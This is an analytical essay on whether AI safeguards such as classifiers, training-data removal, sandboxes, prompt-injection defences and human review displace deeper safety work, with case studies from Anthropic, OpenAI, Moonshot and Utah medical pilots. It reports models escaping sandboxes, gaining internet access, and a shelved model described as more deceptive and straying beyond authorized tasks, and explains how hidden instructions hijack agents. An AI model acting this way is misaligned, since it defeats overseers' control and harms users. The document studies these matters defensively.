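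On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient for such a model.

Anthropic attributes the change to its new classifiers, separate AI systems that check for misuse. If a classifier detects a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user. The same happens if someone seems to be collecting answers to train a competing model. In early data, this switch happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

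These classifiers are a partial safeguard by the rough test of whether the problem is still there when the safeguard is removed. On the day it launched Fable 5, Anthropic also launched Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the hacking safeguards lifted, for a small group of organizations that defend software and infrastructure.

This pair of releases is also good evidence that the classifiers caused the wider release. Anyone could use the model with all the classifiers, while only approved partners could use it without them. Price can't explain this difference in access, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cost the same. It might explain part of the wait since April, because Mythos Preview was more than twice as expensive to use. But Anthropic had also said in April that it hoped to offer Mythos-level abilities to all its users once it had developed strong enough safeguards.

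The underlying model had not become less dangerous by June. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 was comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases. Anthropic's automated tests found little misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, but about as much as in Opus 4.8. The classifiers therefore led Anthropic to release a more dangerous model to the public than it otherwise would have at the time, which is risk compensation.

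The classifiers did well in tests. One outside partner sent Fable 5 harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known tricks for getting round safeguards, and the model complied with none. Anthropic also offered rewards to outsiders who could find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many requests. Nobody found one in more than 1,000 hours of testing, although UK AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can detect them before people use them widely.

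### Why the release may still have been a sound decision

Taking more risk because of a safeguard isn't necessarily a mistake. For simplicity, suppose that people send Anthropic's public models 10,000 dangerous requests, and that Opus 4.8 answers every one it receives. Each of its answers does one unit of harm, while an answer from Fable 5 would do five. Before Fable 5's release, the total harm is 10,000 units. After the release, if the classifiers miss 1% of the requests, Opus answers 9,900 and Fable answers 100, so the harm is 10,400 units, or 4% more. If they miss 10%, the harm rises by 40%.

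Whether the classifiers reduced harm depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. If it had released Fable 5 unprotected, the harm would have been 50,000 units, so classifiers that miss 1% prevented 39,600. If it had instead kept the model from the public, releasing it with those classifiers added 400 units. Anthropic's statements suggest it would have held the model back, at least for a while.

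In this example, the release can't reduce misuse, because blocked requests go to a model that people could already use, so the case for it has to rest on its benefits. The payments company Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, which would have taken a team more than two months by hand. Such benefits could easily justify a small increase in misuse. But most of them go to Anthropic and its customers, while a cyberattack may harm other people, so Guest and colleagues' dangerous valley is possible here.

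The period of restricted access also counts in Anthropic's favor. Defenders could use Mythos Preview to fix software before the public had a model of the same class, so a request that got past the classifiers in June may have done less harm than it would have in April. A longer delay by Anthropic would also have protected people only briefly if another company was about to release an equally capable model with weaker safeguards.

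The classifiers could become weaker after the release. Anthropic deliberately made them too strict so that it could release the model quickly, and said it would reduce the number of harmless requests they catch. It is under considerable pressure to do so. If 5% of a million sessions trigger a classifier and 500 sessions are malicious, at least 99% of the 50,000 interrupted sessions are harmless. Users had already complained about Anthropic's filters blocking harmless requests (Fortune, 2026).

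Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safety interventions when it released Fable 5.1 on September 1. The adjustment would be further risk compensation if it let through some dangerous requests along with harmless ones, but letting through only harmless requests would improve the product without making it more dangerous. Users would be pleased with either change, so their reactions wouldn't show which one Anthropic had made.

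On June 12 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were available again on July 1. Lawfare described the government's new powers in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). An outside authority's power to reverse a release limits how far a company can widen access as its safeguards improve.

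### Removing dangerous material from training

Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot tried to make the model itself less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still well above the previous model's 33%.

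Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.5 percentage points from one model to the next. With it, the score rose by 48, so the removal took back about a sixth of the increase. It did double the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent 81% chance of success, two attempts would succeed at least once 96% of the time. (In practice the gain would be smaller, because some tasks are probably beyond the model however often it tries.)

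Moonshot's safeguard is deeper than Anthropic's in that it changed what the model can do, but Moonshot has less control over the model after release. It made the model's weights public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run the model or train it further. Someone could try to restore the missing skills, as Nielsen feared with Evo 2, and Moonshot can't withdraw the copies or add a new filter to them. Anthropic can still change Fable 5's classifiers or withdraw the model.

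Moonshot's case gives less reason to suspect risk compensation than Anthropic's. Moonshot had published the weights of earlier Kimi models and would quite possibly have published these even without removing the material. If so, the removal made a risky release somewhat less risky. The rise from 33% to 81% doesn't count against the safeguard, because the new model would have been even better at hacking without it. This conclusion would change if evidence showed that Moonshot had intended to keep the weights private before it removed the material.

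### What developers spend on deeper safety work

There is no public data on how any leading developer's alignment staff, computing power or budget changed after it added a particular safeguard. The available numbers are scattered, and most were collected for other purposes.

#### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

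OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken second place to products. The same month, people familiar with the team told Jeremy Kahn of Fortune that it never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it. They said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips.

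The promise was also smaller than it sounds. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would have been due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company's total use grew from 100 units in the first year to 1,000 in the fourth, the team's share would fall from 5% to 0.5% even if OpenAI kept its promise exactly.

In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. This partial safeguard could have contributed to the team's difficulties if it made executives think the team's work was less urgent. But Leike blamed the company's attention to products, and his explanation fits competition at least as well as displacement.

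The available staff figures come from Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence and only about 16 remained. That drop of nearly half is one person's estimate, and it depends on whose work counts as safety. Some of those who left, including Leike, went on to do safety research at Anthropic, so the departures may have hurt the field much less than they hurt OpenAI.

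#### The cost of monitoring

OpenAI's monitoring in 2026 uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company says it won't charge customers for this.

OpenAI therefore has to find the computing power itself. It could run fewer alignment experiments, train its next model more slowly or buy more chips. Only running fewer alignment experiments would displace deeper safety work, and OpenAI's published figures don't show which option it chose. The company says it is investing "aggressively" in alignment research, but outsiders can't compare that investment with earlier years without a budget or staff count for those years.

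#### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic has disclosed much more about its finances as part of its plan to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company has raised $141 billion, has $131 billion on hand and has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. His ten main points about the filing include no figure for safety spending. US accounting rules require companies to report total spending on research and development, but not to separate alignment research from work on model capabilities.

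Even a company that wanted to separate safety spending from product spending would find it difficult, because so much alignment work also improves the product. The company could make its safety budget look larger by counting all such work, or smaller by counting only work with no commercial use. A published figure would still be useful if the company defined safety work the same way each year, because outsiders could then see whether spending fell after it added a safeguard.

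Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives more detail about who could stop a release. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect the majority of the board. In most other shareholder votes, a company owned by the founders holds a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes. Mowshowitz thinks the founders will largely run Anthropic and can overrule the trust if the employees support them. He also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety. The trust's power to choose directors could still be a deep safeguard if those directors were willing to refuse a profitable release.

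#### Research papers

Published research is easier to count than spending. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found few or no papers on some topics, such as the dangers of many AI systems interacting, and didn't expect the companies to have much more incentive to study them in the future.

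This suggests that companies may neglect some kinds of deeper work regardless of what safeguards they have. But a count of papers is a poor measure of effort. A company might publish less because it has cut its research or because it doesn't want to help attackers. It could also publish more papers with fewer researchers, particularly now that AI does a growing share of the work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

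In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. In February 2026 it replaced this promise with plans that don't oblige it to stop. The promise was a form of deeper safety work, and its removal was public and dated, unlike a cut in a research budget.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while its competitors pressed ahead. The company argued that if careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace. On this account, Anthropic dropped the commitment because of competition, as the race models would predict, and partial safeguards had little to do with it.

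Critics didn't accept this. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organized a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) that the organizers cited the February decision and that its signatories accuse Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it. Mowshowitz thinks the share filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He concludes that Anthropic will accept evaluators inside the company but will slow down only if the whole industry does.

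Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview two months after dropping the promise, so it can evidently restrict a model without one. But it was also free to decide in June that its classifiers were good enough. If it had published binding conditions in advance, outsiders could have checked whether the classifiers met them.

In August 2026, Anthropic came closer to offering a safeguard as a substitute for deeper work. OpenAI had just announced a pause in some of its training, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's position that its own guardrails prevent the kinds of misaligned behavior that might make one necessary.

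This resembles the BP vice president's explanation that executives didn't intervene further at Texas City because injury rates had improved. Anthropic may be right, since a pause would achieve much less if its guardrails do prevent the behavior that worried OpenAI. But its researchers Kutasov and colleagues don't think their audits can rule out catastrophic behavior yet. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to reassure customers while a rival was admitting to problems, so its statement doesn't prove that it would have paused without the guardrails.

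### When OpenAI held back

OpenAI's pause followed the July incident involving Hugging Face. Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox and that the company moved resources towards safety. Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It examined each kind of work separately before allowing that work to resume.

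On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the level of hacking ability that its Preparedness Framework calls Critical. It began monitoring all use of Astra with tools. On August 18 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while using smaller runs to gather more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

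According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In October, after a series of incidents, OpenAI announced a longer-term change, saying it was cutting off internet access for frontier model training (Campbell, 2026).

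The company also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

| What OpenAI did in 2026 | What came before it |
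|---|---|
| Stopped some research use of its most advanced models, July | The Hugging Face incident |
| Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest run on hold, announced in August | The same incident, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability |
| Paused training and evaluation, September 20 to October 1 | A research model gained internet access |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Poor results in alignment tests |
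| Ended live internet access in frontier training, October | A series of incidents |

### Whether incidents or safeguards prompted the restraint

Most of these decisions followed a containment failure. OpenAI had been using sandboxes and monitoring for some time, and it took visible failures to make it stop. This supports Guest and colleagues' argument that small failures can be useful warnings. It is a better example than Microsoft's Sydney chatbot because OpenAI clearly changed what it did.

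OpenAI may have trusted the sandboxes too much before they failed. It says it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools. If managers left some runs unmonitored because they trusted the sandboxes, one partial safeguard displaced another. But they may have wanted to save computing power or misjudged which runs were dangerous, and OpenAI's account doesn't show which explanation is right.

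Tests also led to restraint. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without waiting for an attack on anyone outside the company, and evidence of Astra's hacking ability was one of its two reasons for slowing down in August. Its safety framework helped slow its work in this case, despite the gaps that Collman and colleagues criticized. Trammell distinguishes discovering danger from reducing it. Here the tests revealed danger, which gave OpenAI a reason to stop, and it had a reason to start again once stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring reduced that danger.

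Restarting with better safeguards is reasonable if they reduce the danger by more than the next round of training increases it. Risk compensation is also most likely at this point. If the improved sandbox would have contained the old model nine times out of ten, but the next model is better at escaping, the company may be no safer than before the pause. OpenAI now has its strongest models test the containment continually, and a central system can stop the output of a training job within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These measures should become more useful as the testing models improve. But the models and their testers may share weaknesses, in which case the tests would miss the escape routes that matter most.

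The pauses were short. The two that covered training lasted about 25 days altogether, or 7% of a year, and the first applied only to some of OpenAI's models. That is far less than the slowdown from 18 to 69 months in Gan's calculations. Still, OpenAI paused even though Anthropic said it had no need to do the same, so OpenAI could evidently slow down at least a little despite competition.

OpenAI also gave more resources to deeper work during this period, at least in relative terms. As it moved research into more secure systems, it prioritized safety and alignment work over other projects. It began to apply its main alignment techniques at more stages of training and require stronger evidence of good behavior throughout. It describes these changes as additions to monitoring and security, so by its account the safeguards did not displace deeper work. But the changes came soon after embarrassing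 failures, when the company had the strongest reasons to make them. Later budgets would show whether the effort lasted.

The most lasting change could be OpenAI's use of safety cases. In September, OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced them and required one review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

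A record of models that failed these reviews, with the reasons and the length of each delay, would be one sign that the reviews have real power. OpenAI showed with GPT-6.1 Astra that it can turn down a model it had planned to sell. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Outsiders would need the results of the same alignment tests for both models to judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem or accepted more risk.

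## How safeguards shift work between developers and deployers

A safeguard at one company can also lead another company to do less. Suppose a regulator makes a bank filter its chatbot's replies. The developer that sells the model to the bank then has less reason to train the model not to give bad answers, because the bank will catch many of them. In Tsoy's market model the effect ran the other way, and travel agencies did less when the developer did more.

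### When a rule for the deployer backfires

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer and a deployer who work on the same product in turn. The developer brings it to some level of safety, a, and the deployer then raises it to a final level, b. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest case it earns revenue equal to b, which the companies split equally, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

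developer's profit = b/2 − a²

deployer's profit = b/2 − (b − a)²

The deployer moves last, so the calculation starts with its choice. Without regulation, each unit of safety it adds brings in 0.5 in revenue. The marginal cost is twice the amount it has already added, so it stops at 0.25, whatever the developer has done. The developer faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25. The product's total safety is therefore 0.50, and each company earns 0.25 in revenue minus 0.0625 in costs, or 0.1875.

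Now suppose the law requires the deployer, but not the developer, to bring the product's safety to at least 0.40. The product was already safer than that, and the law reduces its safety to 0.40. If the developer does no safety work, the deployer will add the whole 0.40 itself, since it still earns 0.20 − 0.16 = 0.04 and would earn nothing by giving up the product. The developer then earns 0.20, more than the 0.1875 it earned without the law, so it leaves all the safety work to the deployer.

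The same thing happens with any legal minimum, or floor, between 0.375 and 0.50. A developer that supplies nothing earns half the floor, which is more than 0.1875 once the floor is above 0.375. Below 0.375, the developer would lose more revenue than it saved by supplying nothing, so it carries on as before and the law has no effect. A floor just above 0.375 reduces safety the most, by almost a quarter.

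Above 0.50, the deployer would lose money if it had to do all the safety work itself, so the developer must do just enough of that work to keep the deployer in business.

| Rule | Developer supplies | Deployer adds | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Deployer must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
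| Deployer must reach 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Deployer must reach 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and deployer 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With floors of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer, the product is twice as safe as it was without regulation and both companies earn more. A promise between them would not achieve this, because once the developer had supplied 0.50, the deployer could add only 0.25 and earn 0.31, rather than the 0.25 it would earn by keeping its promise. The developer would then earn 0.13, less than it did without regulation, so it wouldn't take the risk. The law makes the promise believable, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation.

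A strict rule for the deployer alone produces an equally safe product, but the developer takes all the profit. Developers may therefore have a financial reason to publicly support regulating "uses" of AI rather than AI models.

### What the result depends on

This result depends heavily on the equal split. In the full model, the companies bargain over the revenue after they learn what the law will be. If they choose the split that maximizes their combined profit, the floor of 0.40 does no harm. They give the developer slightly less than 40% of the revenue. With this smaller share, the developer does less safety work to begin with and would save less by stopping, so stopping is no longer profitable and the product stays at 0.50.

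The floor of 0.49 that Laufer and colleagues use as an example still backfires slightly after this kind of bargaining. The developer gets about 88% of the revenue and supplies 0.245, and the product ends at 0.49 instead of 0.50. Laufer and colleagues prove that for every revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak floor backfires, but they don't show that the loss of safety is usually large.

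The model also treats safety as a single quantity that either company can supply. This is true of some safety work, such as reducing the number of offensive replies, which both the developer and the bank can do. But the bank may be unable to retrain the developer's AI model, and the developer doesn't know which records each of the bank's customers should see. If the developer neglected something that only it could do, the bank might have to stop using the AI model, and the developer would lose the sale.

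A developer also has to be confident that deployers will obey the law, as they always do in the model. If some ignored it, a developer that supplied nothing could end up with a dangerous product and little revenue.

If one state regulates one kind of app, a developer that sells to thousands of companies has little reason to make its model less safe in response, because its other customers would pay less for it. It would have more reason to do so if the rule covered most of its customers. In an example with three deployers, Laufer and colleagues find that regulating only the deployers leaves two of the three products less safe.

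They also simulate almost 50,000 games in which the companies choose performance as well as safety, and weak rules for deployers can backfire there too. In one set of simulations where only the deployer is regulated, the developer works entirely on performance and leaves safety to the deployer. This displacement would be particularly worrying because the developer's effort goes into capability. But these calculations are about hypothetical companies, and they all assume that customers pay for safety, which customers may not do when the harm would mostly fall on other people.

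### Filtering what an agent reads or limiting what it can do

Both developers and deployers can work on the problem of prompt injection. It affects AI agents, which are systems that use tools, such as email or a web browser, to carry out tasks. Someone can hide instructions in a web page or document, and an agent that reads it may follow them instead of doing what its user asked.

Suppose the bank's chatbot becomes an agent that reads customers' bills and pays them. The developer can train the model to ignore instructions in a bill. The bank can add a partial safeguard, such as a filter meant to detect them, or it can do the deeper safety work of designing the agent so that nothing in a bill can make it pay anyone the customer hasn't already approved.

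#### How well they protect

*Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a filter, PromptSentinel-X, that correctly classified 98.5% of its 465 test examples. But those examples came from the same collection as its training data, and the paper warns against comparing such results with results on unfamiliar inputs, which attackers have every reason to write.

Filters and similar checks can also help with an agent's ordinary mistakes. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026) added a guardrail, software that checks an agent's actions, to an agent that had failed 151 test scenarios. The agent then succeeded in 30 of them, and the guardrail wrongly interfered in only 0.5% of cases. It helped more than written safety instructions for all six models tested. With so few false alarms, the guardrail is clearly worth having, but a deployer would be badly mistaken to treat it as a solution, because four-fifths of the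 failures remained.

Other safeguards limit an agent's access. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) proposes that once an agent has read something untrustworthy, it should be impossible for that material to trigger any harmful action. According to the paper, general-purpose agents built on the models of the time were unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, so it recommends building agents that can do less.

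A design called CaMeL shows how this can work. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted material but can't choose any tools. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each piece of information came from. For the bank's agent, the program might find the amount on the electricity bill and pay it to the electricity company. A hidden instruction in the bill can't add a step, because the first model wrote the program before the second model read the bill. The bill could still contain a false amount, so the bank would need another check for that.

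Other designs put permission rules on each tool, or have a model answer separately from each document it finds and then combine the answers, so that a few corrupted documents can't change the result. *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that these protections don't depend on the model resisting the hidden instructions, and that deployers can add them to models they buy from other companies. Deployers therefore don't have to wait for developers to make the models more resistant.

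#### What they cost

The main drawback of limits is lost flexibility. An agent built like CaMeL can't use untrusted material to decide what to do next, which rules out requests such as "read my landlord's email and do what it asks". These may be the tasks that customers most want to hand over.

Limits can also be expensive to run, because AI companies charge for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured how many tokens different defenses used on a standard set of tasks with a 2024 version of GPT-4o. On the typical task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an agent with no defense. A filter that cleaned up what the agent read used 0.51 times as many input tokens and 2.67 times as many output tokens.

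Suppose a task normally takes 10,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and output tokens cost four times as much. CaMeL would make the task about 2.8 times as expensive, while the filter would add about 13%. The extra expense looks hard to justify given the paper's finding that the filter's security was similar or better, but a score on a fixed set of attacks is a poor guide to how the filter will perform against attackers who study it. The paper's full title itself raises the question of whether the field needs stronger benchmarks. CaMeL's limit on what the agent can do holds even for attacks that nobody has thought of yet, as long as the software enforcing it works.

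A bank could sensibly put limits on payments and use a filter for less serious actions, such as drafting a reply. But it may be tempted for commercial reasons to use only the filter, which is cheaper and takes away nothing that customers can see.

### What companies have adopted

Developers leave their customers to do much of the work of limiting what an AI agent can access. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared four large AI vendors and found that all of them explain how to confine an agent in a sandbox, but only OpenAI offers a ready-made one as part of its platform. Anthropic, for example, supplies a sample setup for its computer-use tool but requires customers to provide the sandbox.

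This may be a sensible division of labor, because the bank knows better than the developer which files its agent needs, but it works only if the bank does its part. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9, mostly tools for programmers and agents that use web browsers. Nine had no documented guardrails. Of the 13 agents for businesses, 7 had options for setting up guardrails but no sandboxing or containment.

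Those seven products offer the easy safeguard but not the harder one, which is consistent with displacement. But their makers may never have planned to offer containment, and the products may have undocumented protections. Companies disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, so a deployer would often have little idea how much safety work the maker had already done. In the game, the deployer can see exactly what the developer supplied. A real deployer that can't see this might do too little because it assumes the developer has done more.

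*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that deployers deliberately limit the number of steps their agents take before a person intervenes. According to *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), 68% of the agents in that study took at most ten steps, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate their work. The main reason was reliability. In interviews, practitioners put the quality of an agent's work ahead of security, even though 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

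Limits that exist because agents are unreliable may not last. Agents have improved greatly since 2025, so a company that limited its agent to ten steps because the agent made mistakes on longer tasks has less reason to do so now. If the company removes the limit, it also loses the protection the limit gave against hidden instructions, perhaps without anyone deciding to give that up.

### Human review

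Laws often require a person to approve an agent's actions as a safeguard. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argues that people are mostly unable to do the oversight required of them. Green argues that the policies still legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person makes the final decision. If something goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold the system can blame that person.

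On this argument, human review displaces the harder decision of whether to use the system at all. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and publish both for the public to judge.

Later experiments support Green's doubts about reviewers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists X-rays with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the X-rays correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of the most experienced fell from 82% to 46%. The wrong suggestions evidently led radiologists to make mistakes they would not have made on their own.

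*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better. If this pattern holds, human review will become less useful for many tasks as AI improves, although reviewers might still catch rare but serious mistakes.

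Human review is also too slow to cover every reply from a chatbot with millions of users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report recommends human involvement mainly where a wrong decision could do serious harm, as in healthcare.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is testing human review that is reduced as evidence accumulates. On October 5, 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments for adults. Patients upload photographs of their faces and answer health questions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes three stages.

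| Stage | Patients | What doctors check |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before it goes to the patient |
| 2 | About 500 more | Prescriptions the AI has already issued, in daily reviews |
| 3 | Everyone after that | A sample of prescriptions, once a week |

(Becker's Hospital Review has the second stage ending at the 500th patient, but Zaid Fadul, Nolla's chief medical adviser, described it to KSL, in *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, as covering roughly the next 500.)

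Besides having doctors check the system, the pilot limits what it can treat and prescribe. It can choose only from pre-approved treatments applied to the skin, and it can't treat severe acne. These limits stay in place when the doctors check less, and they keep the likely damage from a mistake small. An unsuitable cream may irritate someone's skin for a day before a doctor notices. That is a tolerable risk for learning whether the system works, but the same schedule would be much harder to defend for heart medicine.

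#### What the checks can detect

One hundred patients are enough to reveal a common mistake but not a rare one. If the system makes an error with one patient in 20, doctors who notice it every time are almost sure to see it in the first stage. If the error affects one patient in 1,000, the chance of seeing it is about 10% in the first stage and 45% by the end of the second. After that, if doctors sampled a tenth of the prescriptions, they would see it about once in every 10,000 patients.

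Nolla tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand, which could have revealed rarer errors. The company also reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases, but clinicians can agree with a wrong recommendation. If the system is wrong in 5% of cases and reviewers catch four in five of these errors, they agree with it 96% of the time and 1% of patients get the wrong treatment. If the system is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers catch only one in five errors, they also agree 96% of the time, but 16% of patients get the wrong treatment. Doctors could tell these two situations apart by deciding on a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, or by reviewing some recommendations that the company had deliberately made wrong.

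#### The earlier refill pilot

Utah had already tried a similar approach with Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, doctors had to check the first 250 renewals in each drug class and would later check a sample of about 10%.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill requires clinical judgment and that nobody had consulted the board. They wanted the state to suspend the pilot, but it refused. The state's main reason, given in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), was that a doctor was still reviewing every refill, so the program was already operating safely.

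This is close to what Green describes, since human review became the justification for going ahead with the pilot. But the review was more than a formality. Doctronic had to demonstrate consistent safety before moving to the next stage, and the state could cancel the pilot. About three months after the launch, every request still needed a clinician's approval. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports no serious safety incidents by then, and rates the risk when the AI and clinicians disagreed as minor to moderate at most. An outside red team found possible weaknesses that a hostile user might exploit. The office had no robust evidence yet that the pilot helped patients.

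Review also led to changes in the system. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the board, reports that the state removed one drug from the list, clarified the process for others and brought in a third party to validate the company's data. The presentation also reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. This comparison is more useful than an agreement rate alone because doctors often disagree about what to prescribe, but agreement with the AI could still be inflated if the reviewers saw its answer first.

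#### Who is responsible

The state's contract with Nolla, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), addresses some of Green's concerns. Nolla can't use its terms of service to escape liability for harm that the AI's prescriptions cause, or suggest in its advertising that Utah endorses the product. It also can't loosen the safety protocol by itself, because all parties must sign any amendment.

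The contract puts these duties on the deployer. If Nolla's system is built on another company's general model, that model's developer has no duties under the contract, as in the version of the game that can backfire. One acne app is unlikely to change how a large developer trains its models. But Utah officials have asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 more proposals, and other states may follow. If rules like these covered most medical uses of AI, developers would have more reason to leave medical safety to the companies that buy their models.

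Fadul wants to extend the acne treatments to patients as young as 13 and sees promise in using AI for urinary tract infections and influenza. A good record with acne creams would be weak evidence for these uses, because a missed diagnosis could do far more harm. Each would need its own period of full review, probably with many more than 100 patients.

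## How to tell layered defense from displacement

From outside, a new filter looks the same whether a company has added it to its deeper safety work or used it as a replacement. A regulator, a large customer or a journalist can ask five questions to help tell the difference:

1. What would the company have released or funded without the safeguard?
2. Did deeper work fall after the company adopted it?
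3. Do the company's safeguards share a failure?
4. Does the company state the risk that remains?
5. What happens when the safeguard fails?

Only the first two are about whether the safeguard changed what the company did. The other three are about how much protection is left, and a company could do badly on all three without having displaced any deeper safety work.

### What the company would have done otherwise

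The best evidence is what the company wrote down before it knew whether the safeguard would work. Suppose a bank's minutes from March show a plan to offer its chatbot to 10,000 customers, and its minutes from June, after the chatbot's filter passed its tests, show a plan for 100,000. The filter probably caused at least part of the increase. Budget requests can provide similar evidence about deeper work, for example if managers rejected a project to limit access to records and cited the filter as their reason.

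A company's later account is less reliable, because the company has a reason to claim that it would have launched anyway and that the filter only improved safety. Plans also change for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a fall in the price of computing power.

Even a decision to hold a model back can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) lists possible reasons for not releasing it, including that it was too specialized, was too dangerous or might help competitors. Releasing Model 2 next year with a new filter would be risk compensation only if Anthropic had held it back because of the danger.

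### Whether deeper work fell

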